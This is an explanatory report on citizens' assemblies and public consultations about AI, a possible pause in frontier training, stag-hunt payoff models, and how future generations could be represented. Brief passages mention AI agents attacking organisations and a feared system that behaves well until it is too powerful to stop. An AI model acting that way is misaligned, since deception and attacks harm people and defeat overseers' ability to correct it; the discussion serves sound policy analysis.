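| Organisations that AI agents have attacked | How they noticed, and how long it took to regain control | Whether people would correct early failures |
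| Workers displaced by AI | Whether anyone can still do the job if the system fails | How far people are coming to depend on machines |

Participants' evidence could change a model's numbers. If records from attacked organisations showed that they usually regained control quickly, forecasters might lower the probability of the $1 trillion damage step in Carlsmith's chain from 65% to 50%, and the final estimate would fall from 5.1% to 4.0%. Evidence of narrow escapes could raise the estimate.

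These witnesses have interests too. Laboratory staff may own shares in their employer, an attacked company may want to look competent, and a displaced worker may have a grievance. They should therefore testify and answer questions, while others decide how much weight their evidence deserves. Their knowledge also helps only if a catastrophe would resemble the smaller failures that came before it. Some researchers fear a system that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop. No witness could have seen such a catastrophe begin, so the panel would have to rely on arguments and laboratory tests.

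## What public deliberations on AI have produced

Since 2023, governments, charities and AI companies have asked groups of ordinary people what they want from AI. The main groups mostly discussed the AI that people already encounter at work, online and in public services. None focused on a pause in frontier training or the danger that a pause is meant to reduce.

| Case | Participants | Length | Question | Result |
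|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11, from a lottery balanced to reflect the population | Four days | What should governments and companies do about AI? | Seven recommendations |
| Public constitution, United States, 2023 | About 1,000, matched to the adult population | Online voting, no discussion | What rules should a chatbot follow? | A list of principles and a test model |
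| Alignment assembly, Taiwan, 2024 | 447, recruited by random text message | One day online | What should happen to scam adverts made with AI? | Proposals, followed by a law |
| Citizens' panel, Belgium, 2024 | 60, by lottery | Three weekends | What should the European Union want from AI? | Recommendations to the EU |
| Civic assembly, Snohomish County, United States, 2026 | 29, by lottery | Three weekends | How should the county government use AI? | 35 recommendations |

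### Panels that advised governments

In November 2023 the British government invited ministers, researchers and company executives to Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of frontier AI. The same week, Connected by Data, a campaign group that wants communities to have more say over data and AI, brought 11 members of the public to a programme of talks in London. The panel called for a global body to govern AI, training to help people adapt, and a continuing national conversation. The global body might help to prevent a catastrophe, but most of the requests concerned who makes decisions and how people would cope with change. The government had not commissioned the panel and did not have to respond to it. With only 11 members, a panel chosen purely by lottery would more often than not include nobody from a minority that makes up 5% of the population.

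Belgium's panel had official backing because the country held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council in early 2024 and wanted citizens' views on AI. But negotiators had agreed on the text of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, before the panel's 60 members first met. The members could hope to influence how officials applied the Act, or a later law, but not what the Act required.

Taiwan held its assembly before deciding how to respond to deepfake adverts that were cheating people out of their savings. The government did not want to censor the internet. According to Tang, then the digital minister, officials texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do, then chose a representative group of 447 people from those who answered. They met online in 44 groups of about ten. Tang has said elsewhere that an AI system in each group showed transcripts, reminded quiet people to speak and limited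 interruptions to five seconds. That July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires platforms to verify advertisers and can make them share liability for victims' losses. The government was already under pressure over fraud, so nobody can say how different the law would have been without the assembly. It is still the clearest case of a public deliberation on AI whose conclusions matched a later decision.

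Taiwan's method would suit a pause less well. An idea left a table only if all ten people could live with it, which Tang says kept the most drastic proposals from getting any further. Suppose 80% of the public supports a pause and the other 20% will not accept one. The chance that a table of ten contains no opponent is

0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, or about 11%

Only about five of the 44 tables would forward a proposal that four-fifths of the country supported. A rule like this favours the default when people don't agree, which for frontier training is that it continues.

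Snohomish County, in Washington State, held a civic assembly on AI that made decisions by supermajority. It followed press reports that local officials in the state had used ChatGPT to answer emails and draft policy. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), the organisers wrote to thousands of residents, balanced the group by demographics, provided childcare and paid each member $500. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* puts the work at around 40 hours. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* had announced 40 members, but the other two accounts give 29.

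A recommendation needed 80% support to pass. The 35 that passed include requiring staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, leaving final decisions to humans, and creating an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees. A proposal that the county should use AI to help employees, without replacing whole departments, got 79%. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it, one fewer than it needed. The final report also lists several dozen proposals that more than half supported, so councillors can see which ones came close. Councillors have said they will consider turning the recommendations into law.

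Some members complained that they could not spend more time on the environmental effects of data centres because the facilitators kept returning to matters that the county controls directly. A few wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the organisers agreed to print them as an appendix. Others asked why they never heard from the county staff whose work they were regulating. The county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, although one of its sponsors on the council had suggested sending them.

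The dispute over data centres may help explain why these panels say so little about catastrophe. Conveners tend to ask about things within their power, and a county council can't pause frontier training. Newer efforts also seem to concentrate on policy closer to home. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists Utah's Common Ground Panels on AI and Engaged California among them. AI was one of many topics for a European panel of about 150 people, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

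### Companies that asked the public

AI companies have power over frontier training, but they have mainly asked the public how chatbots should behave. The most carefully measured attempt came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies new ways of making collective decisions. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written set of values and rules. In 2023 the two organisations invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules and vote on one another's. Participants wrote some 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes, a few dozen each. They couldn't reply to one another, so this was a consultation rather than a deliberation.

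The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution, and it put more weight on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two small models that differed only in which of the two constitutions they used. The models did equally well on language and mathematics, and people who chatted with them found them about equally helpful and harmless. On a test of how often a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the model trained on the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories, which included age and disability.

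Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, takes the experiment as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. The evidence is good on bias, but nobody tested whether the public's model would be safer in the situations that worry forecasters, and the researchers made many choices in turning votes into rules. Landemore also points out that little came of the experiment. A small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and from the model itself. Anthropic has since gathered users' opinions on a larger scale, using an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of them in one week of 2025, but it asked mainly about how they used AI and what they hoped for.

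OpenAI went further in asking how the public might take part in decisions. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told Tang that the company was considering how far a broader group could settle questions of AI policy by deliberating, according to a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. In 2023 the company gave $100,000 to each of ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. In 2025 the company changed parts of the document that sets out how its models should behave, after surveying about 1,000 people in several countries. The survey affected a decision, though OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt.

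Meta, which owns Facebook, has run the largest discussions. In 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two later forums on generative AI, with more than 1,000 people each, covered questions such as whether users should be told they are talking to a chatbot and how long companies should keep users' data. These forums show that people in many countries can discuss technical rules at the same time, but not what those people would say about human extinction.

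### Do people change their minds about the risk?

The most direct evidence of what public deliberations on AI produce comes from a public event at Harvard in March 2026. The audience heard a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares whose title states its thesis. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of 89 people who took the same survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who thought that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of about three people.

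The Harvard audience had chosen to attend, and even before the talk their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in the AI Impacts survey, though the Harvard question assumed that nobody slows AI development down. The audience therefore isn't representative of the public. For someone planning a panel, it matters more whose estimates changed. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while among those who called themselves experts, 20% lowered theirs and none raised it.

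The newcomers may have learned something the experts already knew, or they may have heard a vivid case for alarm and had few counterarguments of their own. A second event, built around a sceptical book, would help to tell these apart. If newcomers then lowered their estimates just as readily, the estimates would reflect who was speaking more than what people had learned. A panel on a pause could run a similar test by splitting its members at random, letting one half hear the worried witnesses first and the other half the sceptics, and comparing their views at several points. If a large gap remained after both halves had heard everyone, the minister would know that the order of the speakers had shaped the result.

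Deliberation often changes opinions on other subjects too. In a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organisers survey a representative group, give its members time and information to discuss an issue, and survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) summarises research showing that average opinions often shift substantially and that participants learn facts. Supporters of rival parties can also move closer together on complex policy questions, though less so on matters of identity.

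Less is known about how long such changes last, and almost nothing is known in the case of AI risk. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought about 500 randomly chosen American voters together for a weekend, and surveyed them again about a year later alongside people who had not attended. The two groups still differed in how they planned to vote and how they then voted. The researchers attributed this largely to the attendees' greater interest in politics, so it doesn't show that each opinion formed that weekend lasted. A panel member who leaves thinking that the risk is 20% might think it is 5% a year later, after reading different articles. The adviser should plan to survey the members again after six months and a year, and tell the minister in advance that the first figures may change.

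In the 2022 forecasting tournament, by contrast, experts and superforecasters argued for months and hardly changed their views. They had already made up their minds, as had the self-described experts at Harvard. A lay panel is therefore more likely to change its mind than a panel of specialists, though not necessarily for the better.

### A global assembly as a witness

In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), Landemore, Sorota and Tang argued for selecting citizens at random to help govern AI. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025), Patel and Wilson reported that organisers were setting up a global assembly, with climate as its first subject, and wanted it to bring public voices into the AI debate. In September 2026 Landemore and Tang proposed an assembly with the narrower job of helping to set the pace of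 frontier AI.

Landemore and Tang describe two races, one inside the other. Companies race each other, and so do the United States and China, and American companies justify the first race by pointing to the second. Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people see in it, where each side does best by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Everyone would rather share the stag, and a hunter settles for the hare only when he stops trusting the others.

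Some invented payoffs make the difference clearer. The table gives one country's result in each case.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

If the chance that the rival will slow down is p, slowing down is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which is p + 2. The country should slow down when

4p > p + 2, which means p > 2/3

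So the country needs to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival won't race, and anything that makes the rival's behaviour easier to trust can end the race. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 3p + 2, which is more than the 4p from not racing, however sure the country is. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance would not end the race.

Whether the actual race is a stag hunt depends on how dangerous each government thinks it is. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if it goes well and nothing if the winner loses control of what it has built. With the other payoffs unchanged, a shared slowdown is worth more than racing alone only if the chance of losing control is above 20%. A government that puts the chance at 1% would prefer to race even if it fully trusted its rival to slow down. Landemore and Tang say that a temporary lead "might ruin everyone, the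 leader included", but experts disagree about that. Their mechanism could keep governments cooperating if they already fear the race, but it would first have to persuade the others of the danger.

They think that assuring those who do fear it requires both verification and a witness that every side finds credible. They see verification beginning with the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. They want the witness to be an independent citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity, because evaluators who depend on one company can't reassure its rivals, let alone a rival government.

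Members of such an assembly could not inspect a data centre themselves, so they would depend on the inspectors for their facts. They could add the judgement of people whom neither Washington nor Beijing had appointed, but the way they were selected might reduce trust in them. If seats followed population, an assembly of 100 would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States, and an American government might well reject its findings for that reason. Members from countries that punish dissent might also feel unable to contradict their own government in public, though a secret ballot would help with this.

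Landemore's plan of August 2026 deals with speed. She wants three layers, each slower and deeper than the last:

- AI systems would ask people around the world what they want AI to do and never to do, and produce a draft statement within months.
- People would then discuss and correct the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
- National and local assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace it.

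She compares the final document to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face consequences for ignoring.

Landemore acknowledges serious weaknesses in the first layer. Users of AI platforms don't represent humanity, and nobody can easily see how a model turns millions of answers into one text. The models may also distort the answers. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. The plan also calls for the heads of the AI companies to run the first stage, but in her essay a month later, independence from those companies is the main qualification for a credible witness. The UN would convene the final assembly, which reduces this conflict, but a statement that began in ChatGPT would probably not reassure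 the Chinese government.

### The UN and the purchasing power of Washington

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign for a permanent place for citizens in international talks. Its supporters include the organisers of the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Connected by Data runs its secretariat for now. In July 2026 the campaign launched a white paper and held events in Geneva, then published steps that would let citizens contribute to the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's forum on AI rules. It wants a global deliberation and many local "community assemblies", and in September it ran workshops to design a toolkit for them.

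Local meetings could reach people whom a single global assembly would miss. But if each group recruits its own members, people with strong views may be overrepresented, as they were in Britain's GM debate, and the results would be hard to combine. The campaign also needs the governments that run the dialogue to agree to listen. It could help the adviser learn how other countries' citizens see a pause, though it has no power to order one.

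In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes giving randomly chosen people some direct leverage over AI developers. A council of 100 Americans would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three model constitutions from candidates submitted by laboratories, research organisations and members of the public. A public submission would need 100,000 electronic signatures. Developers who wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three chosen constitutions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would check the candidates, test how models trained on them behave, and reconvene the council if AI advanced so far that a constitution no longer worked.

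No company would have to take part, but Frazier expects few to give up government business and thinks other large customers would come to prefer the approved models. A developer could always choose the least demanding of the three constitutions, however, so the weakest would set the real standard. Experts from government and industry would write the briefing, which would give companies an early influence on the people who are to judge them. A rule about purchases would also not cover a model that a developer uses only internally, where a loss of control might begin. The council could make the models that the government buys more acceptable to the public, but it would have no say over how quickly anyone trains new ones.

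### Supporters and sceptics

Supporters can point to experience with assemblies on other subjects. Landemore argues that Ireland and France have already tested the process, and that it lacks only a mandate on a larger scale. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, objects that small groups inside companies now set rules for millions of people in private. Rose proposes that the public set values and priorities and that experts work out how to put them into practice. He also cites Tang's finding that trust in Taiwan's government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, after it introduced new digital tools for taking part in politics. But Taiwan also changed its government in 2016 and handled the first year of Covid-19 unusually well, so the tools can't explain the whole rise.

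Several of these supporters have worked on the projects they praise. Siu helps to run the Stanford laboratory that worked with Meta, and Rose used to work on the same programme at Meta. They are still frank about some of the failures. Rose writes that officials and companies saw many early experiments as "nice to have" and kept them apart from their main decisions. The French example is also less encouraging than Landemore suggests, because President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the climate convention's proposals "without filter" but his government then dropped or weakened many of them.

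Sceptics doubt that better mandates would be enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers pay too much attention to random selection and deliberation, and should study the lasting publics that shape what people do together. On this view a panel has little power because it disbands, whereas unions, churches, parties and campaigns remain and can punish a government at the next election for breaking its word. This criticism applies strongly to a pause, which a government would have to defend for a year against companies with much to lose. A panel's report might help the minister announce the pause, but she would need organised support to maintain it.

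Another answer is to have a panel set rules before a crisis begins. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could limit in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and later judge whether they acted legitimately. For example, an assembly might agree that officials may halt training for 30 days after a serious loss of control, but need parliament's consent to continue. It could do this without estimating the probability of extinction. Members of the Snohomish assembly similarly expected new problems to arise that 29 people had not had time to consider, so they wanted their oversight board to sort the county's AI systems by risk and audit them.

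## Representing people who do not yet exist

Even a global assembly chosen by lottery could include only people who are already alive. Decisions about frontier AI may matter just as much to people born a century from now, and if Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives is anywhere near right, future people vastly outnumber everyone who could be invited. This is a problem for anyone who values deliberation on the grounds that it gives a say to the people a decision affects.

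### The exclusion argument

Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace that reason for valuing deliberation from Roman law to the twentieth century. Justinian's code included the maxim that everyone must approve what touches everyone, and the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. Robert Goodin, a political theorist, has since argued that everybody in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed a related test, the discourse principle, under which a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion.

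The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, set out an argument that he thought other theorists had taken for granted without stating. Applied to AI, it runs:

1. Everyone whom a decision affects should take part in making it.
2. A decision about frontier AI affects people who will be born later.
3. People who will be born later cannot take part.
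4. So no decision about frontier AI can meet the standard in step 1.

Step 3 covers more than voting. Unborn people also cannot give evidence, consent, object, or dismiss a representative who fails them. Small children cannot do these things either, but someone who is ten in 2026 can vote by 2034 against a party that gambled with her future. The officials responsible will be dead before anyone born in 2126 is old enough to complain.

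The conclusion follows from the steps, but it counts equally against a minister, a company board and a citizens' assembly, since none of them includes anyone from the twenty-second century. It therefore gives the adviser no reason to prefer a company's decision to an assembly's. It does mean that an assembly could not claim the consent of everyone at risk, however carefully it chose its members. Tännsjö suggests that if a decision cannot include everyone, it might be better to include nobody, because those included will favour themselves. But somebody still has to decide about a pause, and that person will also be alive now and have their own interests.

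Habermas's version is easier to satisfy because it depends on what people could agree to, and future people could agree to many things. But living people have to guess what those things are, and no one from the future can correct them.

Excluding people who do not yet exist also matters less if the danger is close. At today's rates, about 2.6 billion people will be born and 1.2 billion will die in the next twenty years. If nearly all those who die are already alive, about 6.8 billion of the 9.4 billion people living in 2046, or 72%, are alive today. Most victims of a catastrophe in 2046 would therefore be people who could take part now, or whose parents could.

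### People whose existence depends on the choice

Suppose a government orders a pause in AI development for 2027. Some engineers change jobs and move to other cities, where they meet partners they would not otherwise have met. A couple who would have married anyway may conceive on a different night and have a different child. Those children then affect other people's lives. Parfit thought it plausible that, three centuries after a community chose between two such policies, nobody living there would have been born under the other policy. He called the resulting difficulty the non-identity problem. A policy that seems to harm people in the distant future also brings those particular people into existence, so it does not leave any of them worse off than they would have been.

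Tännsjö uses this to reject step 2. Critics objected that future people, whoever they turn out to be, will surely share an interest in not living beside a leaking nuclear waste store. Tännsjö replied that each of them, if their life is worth living, should be glad that the waste was put there, because otherwise someone else would have lived instead. He still thinks it is wrong to bury waste carelessly, but he holds that an act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular.

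Others use "affect" more loosely. They say that bringing someone into existence with a life below some decent minimum harms that person, even if the only alternative was for them never to exist. On this view, step 2 still holds for leaking waste and for a future in which machines treat people badly, but not for extinction, which leaves nobody to fall below the minimum.

These two complications are a problem for a proxy representative, a person appointed to speak for people who cannot speak for themselves. Suppose the minister asks a proxy whether the people of 2300 object to her decision. If she pauses training, the people alive in 2300 owe their existence partly to the pause, and they approve of it if their lives are good. If she doesn't pause and all goes well, a different population exists and approves. If she doesn't pause and everyone dies, nobody is left to object. The proxy has no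 objections to report in any of these cases, and would have some only if people's lives were so bad that they wished they had never existed.

One possible solution is to appoint proxies for everyone who might exist. Tännsjö tested this on a choice between ten billion very happy people and eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If each possible person has one vote, the eleven billion win, which seems wrong. Giving each person votes in proportion to what they would gain from existing produces a better result. If a very happy life counts as 100 units and a life barely worth living counts as 1, the first group has 1,000 billion votes and the second has 11 billion. But 1,001 billion people with lives barely worth living would then outvote the ten billion happy ones. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion.

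Tännsjö accepts the repugnant conclusion but points out that such a parliament would simply implement total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing. With 10¹⁶ possible people and equal votes, everyone alive today would together hold less than a millionth of the votes, so the outcome would be settled before the proxies discussed anything.

He therefore proposes that when the distant future is at stake, democracy should be a way for voters to seek the morally right answer instead of a way to add up interests. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed when this works. If each of 101 voters independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%.

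Living voters stand to gain from cheap AI services and new medicines, while people not yet born would bear much of the harm from a disaster. That shared interest could pull the average voter's chance of judging correctly below 50%, and a larger assembly would then do worse than a small one. The case for consulting the living about the distant future therefore depends on whether something can correct their bias.

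### Reserved seats

In 1983 the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren proposed that legislatures reserve some seats for representatives of future generations. Andrew Dobson, a British political theorist, later suggested that the environmental movement could elect these representatives in place of future voters. The Norwegian philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli also explored reserved seats, and in 2009 he described a rule that would let a third of a legislature's ordinary members delay a bill until after the next election, or force a referendum on it, if they believed it might seriously harm future people.

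Unlike voters, future people cannot authorise a representative or remove one who does badly, which is why Tännsjö calls the idea of reserving seats for them a non-starter. Kavka and Warren compared such representatives to the lawyers and trustees who act for the dead and for unborn heirs. But a trustee works from instructions that somebody had the right to give, and a court can dismiss a trustee who ignores them. A legislator who claimed that future people wanted a pause in AI development, or that they wanted cures sooner, would have no such instructions.

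Dobson's solution gives the seats a real electorate, though one that is alive now. It suits the environment better than AI, because longtermists and people who think slowing AI deprives later generations of its benefits would both expect to choose the representatives. Cremer and Kemp, who object to a small group defining existential risk for everyone, would be unlikely to want the same group to elect representatives for future people. *Public deliberation and the inclusion of future generations* lists pluralism beside non-identity as an obstacle to representing future people. Future people will presumably disagree with one another as much as people do today, so even a perfectly informed delegate could not speak for all of them.

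Ekeli's rule avoids the question of who should represent future generations, but its effect depends on what happens during the delay. Delaying a bill that authorises a dam leaves the valley as it is until the election, while delaying a bill that halts AI training lets companies keep training. A third of the legislature could use the rule to block a pause in the name of future generations.

Byskov and Hyams (2022) looked for living people whom future generations would have reason to accept as their representatives. For climate planning, they chose communities that climate change has already harmed, because those communities know something about what later people will face. They limited the argument to climate. The nearest equivalents for AI are organisations that AI agents have attacked and workers who have lost their jobs to machines. These groups could speak for people who inherit a world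 of frequent AI failures, but not for people who would never be born.

### Asking living people to imagine the future

Japanese researchers have tested a simpler substitute, which they call Future Design. One or more participants play an imaginary future generation and negotiate with the others. An account published by the Intergenerational Foundation traces the idea to a dinner after a seminar in Massachusetts, where a guest explained that the Iroquois had long made decisions with the seventh generation in mind. The town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, tried the method in 2015, with some residents speaking as people of 2060 and others speaking for the present.

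The best-known experiment is by Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*. They recruited 210 students at Kochi University of Technology and analysed the choices of 180, arranged in chains of five "generations" of three people each. The first generation chose between 3,600 yen (Option A) and 2,700 yen (Option B) to share. Choosing A reduced both of the next generation's options by 900 yen, while choosing B left them unchanged. Each generation had ten minutes to decide and could see what earlier ones had chosen, but could not talk to them.

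In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each trio had instructions to negotiate on behalf of later groups. This person's pay came from the trio's own money, so they earned nothing extra for the role.

| | Without an imagined future person | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose the sustainable option | 7 of 25 (28%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| The same, where not all members were prosocial | 0 of 9 | 13 of 21 (62%) |
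| The same, where all three members were prosocial | 7 of 16 (44%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Average length of discussion | 3.5 minutes | 5.9 minutes |

"Prosocial" refers to a questionnaire that measured how much each student cared about other people's results. The role of an imagined future person made the most difference in groups with a less generous member, which are the groups a minister should worry about. It also changed the minds of people who did not have it. Of the 33 students in the role whose final view was clear, 23 favoured the sustainable option, as did 36 of the 67 other members of their groups. In groups without the role, only 21 of 75 people favoured it.

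The evidence is weaker than the gap between 60% and 28% suggests. Later groups could see earlier choices, so groups in the same chain were not independent, and there were only twelve chains. Among the twelve groups that went first and had no earlier choices to copy, five of the seven with an imagined future person chose the sustainable option, compared with one of the five without. The difference is in the same direction, but with so few groups it could easily be due to chance. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students may have wanted to please the professors running the study, and that participants could see the next generation sitting in the waiting room.

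Other studies have found effects of varying size. For *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 950 people in Taiwan and asked about half of them to answer as members of a future generation. This raised the probability of preferring a carbon tax to the existing policy by 11%, though no respondent had to pay the tax. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) had each person make a request from the standpoint of the next generation, then decide from the standpoint of the present. According to Kuo and colleagues, people who did this were 15.8% more likely to choose sustainably. Kuo and colleagues also describe a study in Bangladesh where an imagined future generation influenced villagers but had little effect on city dwellers, and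 another study where it did not increase donations to environmental groups.

People also care more about some descendants than others. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (2025) reports two experiments, one with 1,393 people in arbitrary groups and one with 1,781 people grouped by Japanese or Chinese nationality. Participants chose more sustainably when future members of their own group would benefit, and more selfishly when the benefits would go to the other group. An American panel imagining "future people" might therefore picture future Americans, and conclude that those people would want the United States to beat China to advanced AI. The organisers could include one role for a future American and another for a future Chinese citizen, and see whether the panel's conclusion changed.

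The imagined person fails the same tests as the reserved seat. The researchers choose who plays the role, and nobody in the future can replace someone who plays it badly. The experiment also hides the difficulty of knowing what future people want, because later students obviously wanted more yen. People in 2126 might want a world with superintelligent machines, one without them, or something we have no word for yet. The role does seem able to make living people consider the future, which is useful because they are the ones who will vote.

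### Offices for future generations

Some governments have given the job to an official, and the United Nations has made a promise.

| | Who authorises it | What it can do | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Generations Commissioner, Wales, since 2016 | The Welsh government, under a 2015 Act | Review public bodies and make recommendations, which they must follow or explain why not | The Welsh parliament |
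| Ombudsman for future generations, Hungary, 2008–2011 | Parliament, by election | Investigate complaints, take part in court cases, press for a halt to damaging projects | Parliament |
| UN Declaration on Future Generations, 2024 | Member governments | Nothing that binds anyone | Member governments |

Wales has the longest-lasting of these offices. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a motorway near Newport that the commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed. He cited the cost and the damage to the environment, so her influence on the decision is unclear. The Act gives the commissioner goals to work towards, such as a healthier and more equal Wales. These grew out of a public consultation in 2014, so they are a reasonable guess by people alive then about what future people will want.

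Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, had stronger powers but lost them sooner. A new constitution took effect in January 2012 and merged his office into that of a general ombudsman, with a deputy for future generations. Israel's parliament had already let a similar commission lapse in 2006. Future generations could not fight to keep their representatives, as an ordinary interest group would have. Parliaments can hold such officials to account, which guards against laziness or fraud, but the same power lets them abolish the office as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

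Governments adopted the UN Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, alongside the wider Pact for the Future. They promised to take account of future people's needs and noted a proposal for a special envoy. Campaigners may find the declaration useful for shaming governments, but neither future people nor anyone alive today can enforce it. Whether AI training should continue is mostly up to a few governments and companies, and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales has no authority over them.

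Funtowicz and Ravetz included future generations among the "new stakeholders" in environmental policy, alongside other species and the planet itself, but did not propose a representative for any of them. They relied instead on unofficial advocates, writing that decision makers must not overlook the political force of people with a passionate concern for "those who cannot plead or vote". Conservation groups work this way, but the approach makes the influence of unborn people depend on how many living people care about them and how well those people organise.

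Future people cannot choose their representatives, but this matters less for judging evidence, the job Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted an extended peer community to do. Whether an objection to a number is sound does not depend on who raises it. If an activist for future generations notices that a risk model stops in 2070, the analysts can check her complaint without asking who elected her. She needs authority to speak for future people only if she claims that they have agreed to something.

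### Does counting future people do better?

An expected-value model can count future people even though they cannot attend a meeting, and it can count far more of them than a meeting could hold. It also handles the two complications better than a proxy does. A modeler who adds up wellbeing can compare outcomes in which different people exist, and can count extinction as a loss even though nobody is left to suffer it. But this advantage depends on the modeler's values. A modeler who counts only people who will exist whatever happens leaves out the future people whom extinction would prevent from existing, just as the proxy did.

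Emmelhainz argues in *Intergenerational Legitimacy* that decisions are at least partly illegitimate when they ignore their effects on future generations, so using expert knowledge to represent those generations makes democracy more complete. Climate science supports this argument well, because physicists can predict a good deal about temperatures in 2126 and people will presumably still want to avoid floods, whereas AI forecasters have much less evidence to work from.

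The modeler has to supply the number of future people, among other inputs. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, cite a conservative estimate of 10¹⁴, which is about 10,000 for every person alive and a hundredth of Bostrom's figure. The quality of those lives often matters more. Suppose humanity has a 99% chance of surviving under a permanent ban on advanced AI and a 90% chance without the ban, and that the same number of people live in either future if humanity survives. Two modelers disagree only about how good life would be without advanced AI, as a share of how good it would be with it.

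First modeler, 95% as good: 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94, against 0.90 for building it  
Second modeler, 80% as good: 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.79, against 0.90 for building it

The first modeler favours the ban and the second opposes it, whether there are 10¹⁴ future people or 10¹⁶. Only those future people could say which modeler was right. The model gives them weight, but the modeler has to answer on their behalf.

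Nobody authorised the modeler to represent future people, and future people cannot dismiss the modeler. The model's main advantage over a proxy is that the 95% is written down, so a reader can change it and see how the result changes. A proxy may never state what they think future people want. But the model's openness helps only living readers, who may all share the same blind spot.

### Leaving the choice to them

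Rose (2016), in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, argues that full self-determination for future generations is impossible and that demanding it is self-contradictory. Each generation shapes the next whatever it does, even if it tears up its constitution to address Thomas Jefferson's worry that a lasting one lets the dead govern the living. Rose recommends "reflective paternalism", in which people accept that they are deciding for others and examine how they do it.

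A careful paternalist might try to decide as little as possible. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that once humanity has brought existential risk down to a low level, it should spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything it cannot undo. He calls this the long reflection. The only assumption it needs about what later people will want is that they would like to choose for themselves.

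Some invented numbers show when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose living people have a 60% chance of guessing which of two futures later people would prefer. The right one is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing, so choosing now is worth 60 on average. Waiting costs 10 but lets later people choose correctly, which makes it worth 90. If there is a chance r that somebody closes off the choice in the meantime, waiting is better when

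90 × (1 − r) > 60, which means r < 1/3

With AI, a rival could close off the choice by continuing to train during a pause, or a government could do so by using a lead in AI to make its rule permanent. The adviser therefore has to estimate r before treating delay as the modest option.

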